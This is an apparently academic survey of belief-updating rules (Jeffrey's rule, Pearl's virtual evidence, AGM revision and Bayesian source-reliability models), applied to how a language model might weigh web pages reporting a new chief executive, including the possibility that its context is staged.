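Minimal change is a weaker justification for Jeffrey's rule than it sounds, because the same principle gives odd results in cases the rule doesn't cover. Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of Judy Benjamin, a lost soldier who considers it equally likely that she is in any of four areas, two in Red territory and two in Blue. Headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in a particular one of its two areas. The message seems irrelevant to whether she is in Red or Blue territory. But making the smallest change, as measured by relative entropy, raises her credence in Blue from 50% to about 53%,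 and any odds except even ones would also raise it. Jeffrey's rule doesn't apply to this message, which states a conditional probability, so the example is not a counterexample to it. But the example suggests that the rule needs a better defence than minimal change, such as rigidity, where it holds.

### A new credence or a likelihood ratio

Judea Pearl proposed a different method for uncertain evidence, called virtual evidence. Its input is a likelihood ratio for C, which an agent can supply even if nobody can say exactly what the evidence was. The agent multiplies its odds for C by this ratio, then updates its probabilities for other claims as Jeffrey's rule does.

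Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, distinguish Jeffrey's input, a credence "all things considered", from Pearl's, a shift with "nothing else considered". In their example, the hosts of a party believe that Bill will stay away if Mary comes, and they have just seen Mary dressed for the party. An informant then tells them of a strong hunch that Bill is coming. If the informant knows nothing about Mary, the hosts should weigh the hunch against what they saw, which leaves them undecided about who will come. If the informant has already taken everything into account, the hosts should adopt the informant's degree of belief and conclude that Mary will stay away.

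For a single agent with a known prior, a new credence can be converted into a likelihood ratio and vice versa. Moving from 5% to 32% is the same as multiplying the odds by about 8.9. But only the likelihood ratio can describe the page for models with different priors. If a second model starts at 50%, a likelihood ratio of 8.9 takes it to 90%, whereas setting its credence to 32% makes it less confident in Ben after reading a page that supports him.

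Confusing Jeffrey's rule with Pearl's can lead to large errors. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) gives the example of a disease that 1% of people have and a test that comes out positive for 90% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it. Someone reads the result in the dark and is 80% sure that it is positive. The probability of disease is then 12% by Jeffrey's rule and 3% by Pearl's. The answers differ because the prior probability of a positive result was only about 6%. Jeffrey's rule sets it to 80% regardless of that prior, while Pearl's treats the glimpse as evidence favoring a positive result by 4 to 1, which raises the probability only to about 20%.

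Jacobs describes Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's as improvement, and admits that this leaves it vague which to use. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (Pinzón and Palamidessi, 2025) gives a shorter proof of his theorem that, when an agent's beliefs about a hidden state generate predictions, a Jeffrey update brings those predictions closer to what the agent observed. This fits his description of Jeffrey's rule as correction. In the dark room, though, the choice seems to depend on what the 80% means. Jeffrey's rule is right if the 80% already reflects how rare positive results are, and Pearl's is right if it only describes how well the person can see.

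### Does the order of the evidence matter?

Suppose a model reads two pages and sets its credence in C to 70% after the first and 40% after the second. Each setting overwrites the one before, so the model ends at 40%. If it made the same two settings in the opposite order, it would end at 70%.

Order doesn't matter when updating by likelihood ratios, because they multiply. If the model started at 50%, the first page multiplied its odds by 7/3 and the second by 2/7. Applying the second ratio first takes the credence from 50% to 22% and then to 40%, the same result as before.

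When the two inputs concern different but related claims, the order of updating has a smaller effect. Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, corrects the arithmetic in an example of Jeffrey's, in which one claim starts at 30% and another at 50%. Setting the first to 50% lowers the second to 45%, and resetting the second to 50% then lowers the first to 49%. In the opposite order, setting the second to 50% changes nothing, because it is already there, and setting the first to 50% then lowers the second to 45%. Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order makes no difference exactly when updating on each claim would leave the credence in the other unchanged.

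Some philosophers have regarded this order dependence as a defect, since the same evidence ought to support the same conclusion whatever order it arrives in. The usual reply is that reversing the order of the credences changes the evidence needed to produce them. Going from 50% to 70% takes modest evidence for C, but going from 40% to 70% takes stronger evidence. Rudolf Carnap pointed out in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new credence reflects all the agent's evidence, old and new, so it can't represent the new evidence alone. In 2000 Marc Lange similarly argued that the experiences behind the two sequences would differ.

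Hartry Field had already formalized Carnap's point in 1978. He rewrote Jeffrey's rule so that its inputs were built from ratios of new odds to old odds, called Bayes factors, which removed the order effect. He also took each input to be the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that if each look at the cloth contributes the same factor, someone who keeps looking will approach certainty without learning anything new.

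Wagner keeps Field's mathematics but drops the claim about stimuli. In a 2002 paper, Wagner concludes that the order effect "has caused much unjustified concern", because identical learning means identical Bayes factors, not identical posteriors. These factors have to be ratios of odds. Jeffrey once tried ratios of probabilities instead, but an agent can't double a credence of 60%, and in his own example the resulting probabilities added up to more than 1.

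Wagner seems to be right that the order effect comes from how we describe the input. But then Jeffrey's rule alone can't show that a model has made an error when it reads the same two independent pages in two orders and reaches different conclusions, because any pair of final credences is compatible with the rule if we choose the inputs to match. Garber's objection is still a reason to be careful with likelihood ratios, since a second look at the cloth, like a second copy of the same article, should get a ratio close to 1.

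### Evidence that undermines earlier evidence

Jonathan Weisberg raised a different objection in 2009. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a cloth is green and, independently, a 10% chance that the lamp above it gives green light. The cloth looks green at a glance, so the observer's credence that it is green rises to 83%. The observer then learns that the lamp gives green light. Any cloth would look green under such a lamp, so the credence should fall back to 50%.

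If the observer used Jeffrey's rule with "the cloth is green" as C, the credence stays at 83%. Before the glance, the observer considered a green lamp equally likely whether or not the cloth was green. Rigidity preserves these conditional credences, so the lamp and the cloth remain independent after the glance, and learning about one does not change the observer's credence about the other.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule where rigidity clearly fails. The glance should have changed the probability of a green lamp given that the cloth isn't green, because a green lamp would explain why such a cloth looked green. The remedy is to use a finer set of possibilities that covers both the cloth and the lamp. Suppose that in plain light a green cloth looks green 90% of the time and other cloths 10% of the time, and that under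 the green lamp every cloth looks green 90% of the time. After the glance, "green cloth, plain light" has a probability of 75%, and the other three combinations have about 8.3% each. The total for green is still 83%, but learning that the lamp is green now lowers that to 50%.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that there is a problem. Gallow thinks there is one and proposes a new updating rule for evidence whose significance depends on the agent's background theories. The rule reduces to ordinary conditioning when the evidence doesn't depend on them.

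Wagner's defence saves the rule but makes it much less convenient, because the observer now has to supply new credences for four possibilities instead of one claim. The obvious way to find them is the full Bayesian calculation that Jeffrey hoped to avoid. A model that may later learn something about how reliable a web page is faces the same difficulty.

### Where does the new credence come from?

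Jeffrey's rule has an input problem because it spreads a new credence through an agent's other beliefs without determining what that credence should be. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, notes that even the two-way version of the rule allows many belief states to change into an arbitrary one, so following the rule doesn't guarantee a sensible response to evidence.

Suppose three models start with a credence of 5% in Ben and 12.5% in a new strategy, then read the same page about Ben. The first raises these credences to 32% and 26%, and the second to 99% and 59.5%. The third raises its credence in Ben to 32% but leaves its credence in a new strategy at 12.5%. The first two follow Jeffrey's rule exactly, though the second may be absurdly gullible. The third breaks it, assuming that rigidity holds. The rule is therefore useful for checking whether a model adjusts its other beliefs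 to match a change in one, though not whether that change was too large. AGM's closure postulate is useful in the same way, but it doesn't deal in degrees of belief.

An agent could fill the gap by copying the credence of whoever made the report. Jacobs mentions a system of software agents in which an agent replaces its credence in a shared variable with that of the agent it is communicating with. This is reasonable if the other agent is well calibrated and knows everything the first one does. Whoever wrote a web page that names Ben rarely meets that standard, and usually states no credence at all.

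### Updating on the claim or on the way it was reported

Even with a well-chosen credence, an agent can reach wrong conclusions if it ignores how it got the information. Grünwald and Halpern distinguish a naive space, which contains only the possible states of the world, from a sophisticated space, which also includes what the agent would be told in each state.

The main examples are the Monty Hall puzzle and the older three prisoners puzzle. Two of the prisoners a, b and c will be executed, and a, who doesn't know which, thinks his own chance of execution is two in three. He asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully answers "b". In the naive space, a rules out the possibility that b survives, and his chance of execution falls to one in two. But he would have reasoned the same way if the jailer had said "c", and he already knew that the jailer would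 name one of them.

In the sophisticated space, a's chance of execution depends on how the jailer chooses whom to name. If c survives, the jailer has to say "b", but if a survives, he can say "b" or "c". If he picks between them at random, "b" is half as probable when a survives as when c does, so a's chance of execution is still two in three. If he names c only when he has no alternative, the naive answer of one in two is right when he says "b". But if he says "c", b must be the survivor and a is certain to die. Grünwald and Halpern show that no way of choosing makes the naive calculation right for both answers.

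The general condition, which statisticians call coarsening at random, requires the agent to be equally likely to receive the report in every possible world where its content is true. Otherwise, receiving the report gives the agent information beyond its content. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only if no two possible reports can both be true.

A stricter version has been proved for Jeffrey's rule. Even if the inputs are calibrated, the new credence in a hypothesis H is right in general only if the input is equally probable in every world where the claim C is true, and equally probable in every world where C is false. This condition can hold when all the inputs concern the same claim and are connected to the rest of the world only through it.

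News about companies could easily violate it. Suppose journalists are three times as likely to write about Ben's appointment if he is going to change the company's strategy as they are if he isn't. The page may still justify a credence of 32% that Ben has the job. But the probability of a new strategy given that he has it rises from 60% to about 82%, because the existence of the page is itself a sign of change. The overall credence in a new strategy should then be 33% instead of 26%.

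Working in the sophisticated space avoids such errors, but it requires a probability for every message the source might have sent in each situation. Grünwald and Halpern point out that these probabilities are often unclear, and that an agent may not know which messages to consider until one arrives. Judy Benjamin, for example, probably would not have anticipated a radio message about conditional odds.

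A language model has one advantage over someone looking at cloth by candlelight, which is that it can be certain what its evidence says because the evidence is an exact sequence of words. It could condition on that text in the ordinary way and derive its new credence in the claim instead of having to choose one. This would require a likelihood ratio for the text.

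## How does a Bayesian model of source reliability set the size of an update?

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) derives the likelihood ratio for a report from two estimates about its source. The paper is about scientific instruments, but Bovens and Hartmann later used the same model for witnesses, and it also works for web pages.

### The reliability formula

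In this model a source is either reliable or unreliable, and the reader, who may be a person or a language model, doesn't know which. A reliable source asserts a claim C if C is true and never if it is false. An unreliable source asserts C with a fixed probability a, whatever the truth. If r is the reader's credence that the source is reliable, then:

P(report if C is true) = r + (1 − r) × a

P(report if C is false) = (1 − r) × a

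If C is true, the report can come from a reliable source or from an unreliable one that happens to be right. If C is false, only an unreliable source can produce it. Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = 1 + r / ((1 − r) × a)

The derivation assumes that, before the report, the reader's trust in the source doesn't depend on whether C is true. This is usually harmless, since Ben's appointment doesn't make a website more or less reliable.

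Hardly any real source is either perfect or random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) defend the model in *Formal models of source reliability* as the least a reader could assume about an unfamiliar source. Under the model, the reader treats a partly reliable source as one that could be either perfect or random.

In the chief-executive case, let r be 0.8 and a be 0.5. The page would name Ben with probability 0.9 if he has the job and 0.1 if he doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds for Ben rise from 1:19 to 9:19, which raises the credence from 5% to 32%, the figure that Jeffrey's rule had to take as given.

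The report also changes the reader's trust in the page. A reliable page would name Ben only if he has the job, which the reader thought 5% likely, while an unreliable page would name him half the time. An unreliable page is ten times as likely to name him, so the odds that the page is reliable fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, and trust falls from 80% to 29%. In general, a report multiplies these odds by the prior credence in the claim divided by a, so trust rises only if that credence was greater than a.

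So the reader believes the claim more than before but trusts the page less. People seem to react similarly. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that people trust a source less after it makes an unexpected claim. An experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supports Bovens and Hartmann's account of how trust changes.

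### What would an unreliable page have said?

The value of a matters as much as the value of r. A common default for a is 0.5, which suits a source that answers yes or no. But a page about a chief executive could name any of many people, so an unreliable page would rarely name Ben by chance. If a is 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 201, and one report raises the credence that Ben is the chief executive to 91%. Trust in the page also rises to 91%, because the claim's prior probability was higher than a.

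This table gives the credence in Ben after one report, starting from 5%:

| | a = 0.02 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 73% | 37% | 14% | 10% |
| r = 0.8 | 91% | 68% | 32% | 21% |
| r = 0.95 | 98% | 91% | 67% | 51% |

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) uses a similar formula as a benchmark for language models on multiple-choice questions. The formula assumes that a source gives the right answer with probability r and otherwise picks one of three wrong answers at random, so the likelihood ratio is 3r / (1 − r). At r = 0.8, the ratio is 12. If there were only one wrong answer, the ratio would be 4, because the source would give that answer every time it was wrong.

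Some wrong names are more likely to appear than others. If Ben used to run the company, or runs another one with a similar name, a carelessly written page is far more likely to name him than to name a stranger. A reader should therefore ask how this particular error could have come about, as well as how often the page is wrong.

A source's motive also affects a. Suppose the page belongs to a group that wants Ben to have the job and, if it isn't reporting honestly, will say he has it whether or not he does. Then a is 1, and the credence rises only to 21%, even if the reader still thinks there is an 80% chance that the group is reporting honestly. If Ann's own press office names Ben, a is close to 0 because the office has no obvious reason to invent this, though the two sources could be equally well informed. Merdes and colleagues note that other researchers separate reliability into parts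 such as truthfulness, bias and accuracy, which is more realistic but gives the reader more to estimate.

### A second page

Now suppose that a second page, with the same r and a of 0.5, also names Ben. Suppose too that the pages are independent, meaning that once we know whether Ben has the job, the content of one page doesn't change the probability of the content of the other. Their likelihood ratios then multiply to 81, and the credence that Ben has the job rises to 81%.

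Trust in the first page recovers to 72%. If Ben has the job, a page that names him is reliable with probability 0.8/0.9, or 89%, and if he doesn't, the page is certainly unreliable. Multiplying 89% by the 81% probability that Ben has the job gives 72%.

If the second page copied the first, it would have named Ben whether or not he has the job, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 32%.

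A repeated report from the same source falls between these cases in Bovens and Hartmann's model. They prove that it always adds some support, assuming that an unreliable instrument produces a fresh random answer each time. Two reports from one such page would raise the credence in Ben to 47% and leave trust in the page at 44%. The assumption makes sense for a faulty thermometer, but a web page that was wrong this morning will probably contain the same mistake this afternoon. A language model that opens the page twice should therefore treat the second reading as a copy.

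If a source does answer afresh each time, its consistency is useful evidence. In one example, two positive reports from a single instrument raise the credence in a hypothesis from 50% to 80%, while one positive report from each of two independent instruments raises it to 77%. The instruments in this example are probably unreliable, but an unreliable instrument would seldom give two positive reports in a row. When r or a is higher, reports from two instruments raise the credence more.

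Agreement on something improbable can also be more convincing than agreement on something plausible, because unreliable witnesses are less likely to agree on it by chance. Bovens and Hartmann's *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Suppose that two independent witnesses, each with a 50% chance of being reliable, pick the same suspect, and that an unreliable witness picks at random. With two suspects, the first witness raises the credence in that suspect's guilt from 50% to 75%, and the second raises it to 90%. With 100 suspects, the first raises it from 1% to just over 50%, and the second raises it to 99%.

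### Sources that are usually wrong

An unreliable source in this model answers at random, so its reports carry no information but don't tend to mislead either. Merdes and colleagues mention adding a third type of source, a liar who always says the opposite of the truth. If the 20% doubt about the page is split equally between random answers and lies, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 5.7, and the credence in Ben rises to 23% instead of 32%.

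Erik Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability. Let x be the probability that a source's report is correct. At x = 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at 0 it is always wrong. A reader spreads its credence over the possible values of x and, for a single report, uses their credence-weighted average, M. The likelihood ratio is M / (1 − M). If M is below 0.5, a report in favor of a claim lowers the reader's credence in that claim.

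After each report, the reader also revises its credences about x, the source's reliability, shifting credence toward the values that made the report more probable. If the claim looked improbable, credence shifts toward low values of x, so the reader trusts the source less.

This can go wrong if the reader handles the reports one at a time. In one distribution that Merdes and colleagues use, credence rises steadily from zero at x = 0, and M is two thirds. A page names Ben three times, as if its source answered afresh each time. The first report raises the credence in Ben from 5% to 9.5% and lowers M to 0.52. The second raises the credence to 10.4% and lowers M to 0.43. The third then lowers the credence to 8.1%, even though it also names Ben.

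Considering all three reports together gives a different credence that Ben has the job: 9.5% after one report, 13.6% after two and 17.4% after three. The first report should link the reader's opinions about Ben and the page, because the page is probably good if Ben has the job and probably bad if he doesn't. A reader that stores only separate opinions about Ben and the page loses that link. It also reaches different conclusions when the same reports arrive in a different order, which Merdes and colleagues find hard to defend as rational.

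They accept that the joint calculation is correct, but consider it unrealistic for people, who would have to remember every report and start again each time a new one arrived. A language model is better placed to do it, at least within one conversation, because all the pages are still in its prompt.

The joint calculation has its own problem, because the initial opinion about the source may never lose its influence. Suppose a source answers afresh thousands of times and names Ben in two thirds of its answers. Either Ben has the job and the source is right two thirds of the time, or he doesn't and it is right one third of the time. The answers fit both explanations equally well. With the distribution above, the reader considers the first kind of source twice as probable as the second, so its credence in Ben settles near 9.5% and further answers don't move it.

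### Is it worth learning whom to trust?

To learn how reliable a source is, a reader needs something to compare its reports with. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) distinguishes two methods. The reader can check past reports against what turned out to be true (outcome-based), as is possible with pregnancy tests, or against what the reader currently believes (belief-based). Both models of learned trust described above are belief-based.

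Merdes and colleagues tested these models in simulations where an agent received ten reports from one source about one claim. They varied the source's accuracy and how often such claims were true, with 1,000 runs for each combination. Agents that learned how much to trust the source as they read the reports one at a time were about as accurate as an agent that kept its trust fixed at 66%. None of these agents coped with a source that was usually wrong. An agent that starts out trusting a source can't tell a consistent liar from a consistent truth-teller, even if the agent's model allows for liars.

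Olsson's agents were better at detecting misleading sources when their prior was the true frequency of such claims. But when that frequency was close to 0 or 1, they relied on it so heavily that they virtually ignored the reports. A language model that is confident in its memories faces a similar risk, because the confidence that helps it detect bad sources can also lead it to ignore reliable ones.

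These simulations are a fair test of reading reports step by step, but not of the joint calculation. The simulated agent also has no information about the source except what the source says about a single claim. A model that reads web pages usually has more information, such as who runs the site and whether the site's other statements are correct.

### What if the whole context is staged?

So far, each page's reliability has been independent of the others'. A language model may also treat it as possible that someone invented everything in its prompt, perhaps for a test, a joke or a piece of fiction. Gemini 3 concluded something like this about Karpathy's articles. The possibility is reasonable to consider, because researchers such as Zhou and colleagues do put false statements in prompts to see how models respond.

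Let s be the credence that the context is staged. In the simplest version, staged pages all name Ben, whether or not he has the job, and genuine ones are independent with r = 0.8 and a = 0.5. For n pages that name Ben:

P(pages if Ben has the job) = (1 − s) × 0.9ⁿ + s

P(pages if he doesn't) = (1 − s) × 0.1ⁿ + s

The table gives the resulting credence in Ben, with the credence that the context is staged in brackets.

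| Pages naming Ben | s = 0 | s = 1% | s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% (0%) | 30% (7%) | 15% (64%) |
| 2 | 81% (0%) | 68% (17%) | 18% (83%) |
| 5 | over 99.9% (0%) | 76% (25%) | 15% (89%) |
| 10 | over 99.9% (0%) | 65% (37%) | 11% (93%) |

A reader that begins with a 20% suspicion hardly changes its mind about Ben, however many pages it sees, and becomes more suspicious instead. Even a 1% suspicion limits the update, because the likelihood ratio for Ben can never exceed 1/s, or 100. Ten pages are also less convincing than five, because if the pages were genuine, at least one of the ten would probably have been out of date.

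Whether this is reasonable depends on s and on the assumption that a staged context would certainly name Ben. That assumption is usually too strong. Someone inventing a chief executive could choose any of dozens of names, just as an unreliable page could name any of them. If a staged context would name Ben only 2% of the time, two pages raise the credence in Ben to 74% even with s at 20%, and the credence in staging falls to 9%. The general suspicion that "this could all be fake" fits any evidence, so no particular piece of evidence should raise its probability much.

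The reply is weaker for claims with few alternatives. Someone trying to fool a model about the date would naturally choose the year after its training data ends. The model then needs a sensible value for s, which depends on how often people stage such contexts where the model is used. It can also look for evidence that would be hard to stage, such as the results of a search it chose itself, although a thorough enough test could fake those too.

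The size of an update also depends on how the reader's beliefs are connected. Bovens and Hartmann consider an instrument whose reliability rests on a background theory. In their example, the hypothesis under test has a prior of 10% and the theory has a prior of 26%. If the two are unrelated, a positive report lowers credence in the theory to 7% and raises credence in the hypothesis to only 16%. If the theory is more probable when the hypothesis is true, credence in the theory stays above 17% and credence in the hypothesis reaches 20%. For a language model, "my search tool is real" is likewise more probable if "time has passed since my training" is true, because developers attach search tools to models that are in use after training. A model that takes this connection into account will lose less confidence in the tool when the results are surprising.

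A high credence that the evidence is staged doesn't determine what the model should answer, either. If a user is writing a novel in which Ben runs the company and asks who runs it in the novel, the right answer is "Ben."

### Can judging sources by one's own beliefs entrench a mistake?

Suppose that an accurate, up-to-date page names Ben as chief executive and Cara as finance director. A language model with old training data gives each claim a credence of 5% and treats them as unrelated. With r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the first claim alone would raise the model's credence in it to 32%. After both claims, trust in the page falls to 4% and the credence in each claim is only 9%. The model trusts the page less as the page makes more claims that the model finds unlikely, so its credences stay close to where they started.

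Bovens and Hartmann found a related effect with instruments. A second positive report, about a different consequence of the same hypothesis, can lower confidence in that hypothesis if the instrument's reliability was in doubt and the consequences were improbable.

The model's mistake here is in its estimates. If an unreliable page would name Ben or Cara only 2% of the time each, the same two reports raise both trust and the credence in each claim to 96%. The two appointments are also related. If the model accounts for its training having ended two years ago, it should expect several posts to have changed hands, and one change makes others more likely. Better estimates remove most of the problem, though a reader with bad estimates may not be able to tell from the pages alone that they are bad.

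*Bayesian Belief Polarization*, by Jern, Chang and Kemp, shows that two people can rationally move apart in their beliefs after seeing the same evidence, though psychologists have often treated this as a sign of irrationality. If the evidence depends only on whether the claim is true, and the two people agree on how it does, their beliefs must move in the same direction whatever their priors. But if something else also affects the evidence, such as whether a publication is reputable, their beliefs may move in opposite directions.

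In one example, two managers learn that a candidate's CV mentions an entry in a directory of notable people. A qualified candidate is likely to appear in a reputable directory, while an unqualified candidate is more likely to mention a disreputable one. The first manager is 90% sure the directory is reputable, and the second is 10% sure. With the probabilities in the example, the first manager's credence that the candidate is qualified rises from 60% to 90%, and the second's falls from 40% to 21%. The managers agree about how a candidate's qualifications and a directory's reputation affect what a CV mentions, and disagree only about this directory and this candidate.

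To see whether such cases were rare, Jern and colleagues drew probabilities at random for several small networks of three variables, with 20,000 trials per simulation. In one network with only two possible values for the third factor, two people's beliefs never moved in opposite directions. In the others they did so in about 10% to 23% of trials, counting both beliefs that moved apart and beliefs that moved closer together. Random networks needn't resemble everyday disagreements, so the simulations show only that the effect doesn't require very unusual probabilities.

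When reports conflict, two readers with the same prior can move in opposite directions because they trust different sources. For example, one site says that Ben has the job and another says that he doesn't. Both readers start at 50% that he has it. The first reader gives the first site an r of 0.8 and the second site 0.2, while the second reader gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With a at 0.5, the first reader moves to 86% and the second to 14%.

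Olsson (2020) argues in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* that the agents in his simulations polarize because they judge sources by their existing beliefs and allow for sources that are systematically wrong. In his example, John's credence in a true claim is 25% and Mary's is 75%. Both think a source is probably about as reliable as a coin toss, but could be somewhat better or worse. When the source first asserts the claim, neither credence changes, but Mary comes to trust the source more and John comes to trust it less. When the source repeats the claim, Mary's credence goes up and John's goes down.

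This case is weaker than it looks, because Olsson's agents process reports one at a time. Their opinions about the source are symmetrical around 50% accuracy, so evaluating all the reports jointly gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, however many times the report is repeated, and John and Mary should stay at 25% and 75%. In another version, Mary begins slightly trustful and John slightly distrustful, and they end up almost certain of opposite conclusions. They would still diverge under a joint calculation, because they disagreed about the source from the beginning.

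Olsson adds that the average credence in the truth can rise even as people polarize. If John starts at 10% and Mary at 75%, the average rises from 42.5% towards 50% as John's credence approaches 0% and Mary's approaches 100%. But anyone relying on John is worse off, because he has become almost certain of something false.

Distrusting sources that disagree can also make a whole group less accurate. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulated researchers who share honest results about which of two actions works better, but put less weight on results from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. The groups could split into stable camps, and their beliefs were typically less accurate as a result. In simulations by von Sydow and colleagues, networks of agents that learned whom to trust approached the truth faster at first than networks with fixed trust. When sources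 were right 66% of the time, the fixed-trust networks later became more accurate, partly because some of the learners had come to treat opposing reports as evidence for what they already believed.

Bayes' rule does forbid some forms of entrenchment. Before reading the page, the reader thinks there is a 14% chance that it names Ben, which would raise their credence to 32%, and an 86% chance that it doesn't, which would lower their credence to about 0.6%. The probability-weighted average of these two credences is 5%, the same as the prior. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions therefore make predictable polarization irrational, whatever people's background beliefs or patterns of trust. Under those assumptions, John and Mary may move apart, but neither can expect in advance to become more confident. Dorst rejects the assumptions and argues that predictable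 polarization can be rational.

Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favors red after every spin, whatever color comes up, which no Bayesian could do. A language model would make the same error if it treated both agreement and disagreement between pages as evidence that someone had staged them.

### Estimating r, a and dependence

The practical objection is that the reader rarely knows r or a, and the earlier table shows how much the update depends on them. For a single report, a reader who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1 can use the average, 0.8, and get exactly the right answer. But the update will be wrong if the average itself is wrong. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, simulated the effects of misjudging evidence. In some conditions agents still reached accurate beliefs,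 while in others no strategy helped.

One can often estimate a source's reliability by checking it on questions with known answers. Bovens and Hartmann describe archaeologists who test a dating technique on objects with dates carved into them. A language model could check a page in the same way, with facts that it knows well and that are unlikely to have changed. If the page is right about two such facts, and an unreliable page would have been right about each half the time, r rises from 80% to 94%. The report about Ben then raises the credence in him to 63% instead of 32%.

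Such checks need reliable answers. If the second source is doubtful and both sources make the same improbable statements, their agreement can make the first source less credible. Von Sydow and colleagues also observe that nobody is ever perfectly certain of an outcome, so checking reports against outcomes could lead to an infinite regress. They accept, though, that the difference between an untested source and a known outcome is clear enough in practice. For a widely used website, developers could collect a long record of claims and outcomes. For a page that nobody has seen before, the best available estimate of reliability may be an average for similar pages.

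Dependence between sources may be harder to estimate, because pages seldom reveal where they got their information. The formula can allow for it with one more number, c, the probability that the second page copied the first. The likelihood ratio for the second page is then:

(c + (1 − c) × 0.9) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.1)

With c at 0, the two pages bring the credence in Ben to 81%, as before. A 20% chance of copying reduces this to 61%, and a 50% chance reduces it to 45%. Even a modest chance of copying removes much of the support that a second page provides, so a reader who counts pages and ignores this possibility will be far too confident.

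The text of two pages sometimes helps show whether they share an origin. They probably do if both misspell Ben's surname in the same unusual way, and they are more likely to be independent if they give different but compatible details of his appointment.

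## Where do the three standards agree, and where do they conflict?

The three standards treat the page that names Ben as chief executive differently. Under AGM revision, a model that gave the claim a 5% credence now accepts it. Under the source model, the credence rises only to 32%, assuming an 80% chance that the page is reliable and a 50% chance that an unreliable page would name Ben. Jeffrey's rule takes the new credence as given and updates the model's other credences to match.

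| | AGM revision | Jeffrey's rule | Source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim that Ben has the job | A new credence in that claim | The fact that the page names Ben |
| Ben has the job (5% before) | Accepted | Whatever figure it is given | 32% |
| The strategy will change (12.5% before) | Depends on the ordering | 26%, if given 32% | 26%, if the page bears on strategy only through Ben |
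| The page is reliable (80% before) | Not represented | 80% | 29% |

The standards' verdicts on Ben get closer as the source becomes more reliable. If the model were 99.9% sure that the page was reliable, its credence in Ben would rise to 99%, which is acceptance for most purposes. The standards therefore conflict mainly over ordinary pages, whose reliability is less certain.

### Does 32% count as belief?

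Comparing AGM with the source model requires a threshold for belief. Under the Lockean thesis, an agent believes a claim exactly when its credence in the claim reaches the threshold. The threshold must be above 50%, or the agent could believe both a claim and its negation. *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (Shear and Fitelson, 2018) turns this into a method of revision. The agent conditions its credences on what it has learned, then believes every claim whose credence reaches the threshold.

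A 32% probability that Ben has the job is too low to count as a belief under any threshold above 50%. With a threshold of 82%, the model starts out believing that he doesn't have the job (95%) and ends with no opinion, because the probability that he doesn't has fallen to 68%. To end up believing that he does, the model would have to be about 98% sure that the page was reliable.

Shear and Fitelson's method always satisfies the success postulate because their agent learns the claim itself, and the probability of any claim given itself is 1. Any Bayesian who treats the claim as learned therefore agrees with AGM on success. A model that reads a web page conditions on the report instead, and Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern stress this difference in *Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations*.

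Boutilier and colleagues also object that success gives priority to the most recent observation. An agent that reads ten pages naming Ben and then one naming Ann must believe the eleventh. In their own theory, an agent can decline to believe an observation but accept the same claim more readily next time, much as a model at 32% after one page needs less evidence from a second.

### A belief that AGM keeps and conditioning drops

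A second conflict remains even if the model learns something for certain. Suppose a model is 85% sure that Ann is still chief executive, and considers it 30% likely that a rival bought the company last year. Its credences are:

| | Ann still has the job | Ann has left |
|---|---|---|
| A rival bought the company | 20% | 10% |
| No sale | 65% | 5% |

With a threshold of 82%, the model believes that Ann has the job, along with everything that follows from this, and has no opinion about whether the sale happened. It then learns for certain that the sale happened. This contradicts none of its beliefs, so AGM's vacuity postulate requires it to keep them all and add the sale. (Shear and Fitelson use an equivalent postulate called preservation.) But its credence that Ann has the job is now 0.20 / 0.30, or 67%. This is below the threshold, so a model that follows its credences must drop that belief.

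Philosophers have long known that thresholds and AGM conflict over lotteries. An agent with a threshold of 82% believes that each ticket in a fair hundred-ticket lottery will lose, but also that one will win, so its beliefs are inconsistent. The sale is a more informative case because the model's beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence both before and after, which leaves only the question of whether evidence that does not contradict a belief can be a reason to give it up. Under AGM, it cannot. Voorbraak notes that conditioning can change old degrees of belief even when the input is consistent with them.

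An AGM agent might argue that because it believed Ann had the job and has now learned of the sale, it may deduce that she survived the sale. Shear and Fitelson reply to this kind of argument that the agent must still hold its premises while it reasons from them. In their example, an urn contains four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. An agent with a belief threshold of 85% believes that the object it draws will be black or a circle (90%). If it then learns that the object is red, it could use that belief to infer that the object is a circle, but the news has also reduced its credence in the belief to two thirds, which is below its threshold.

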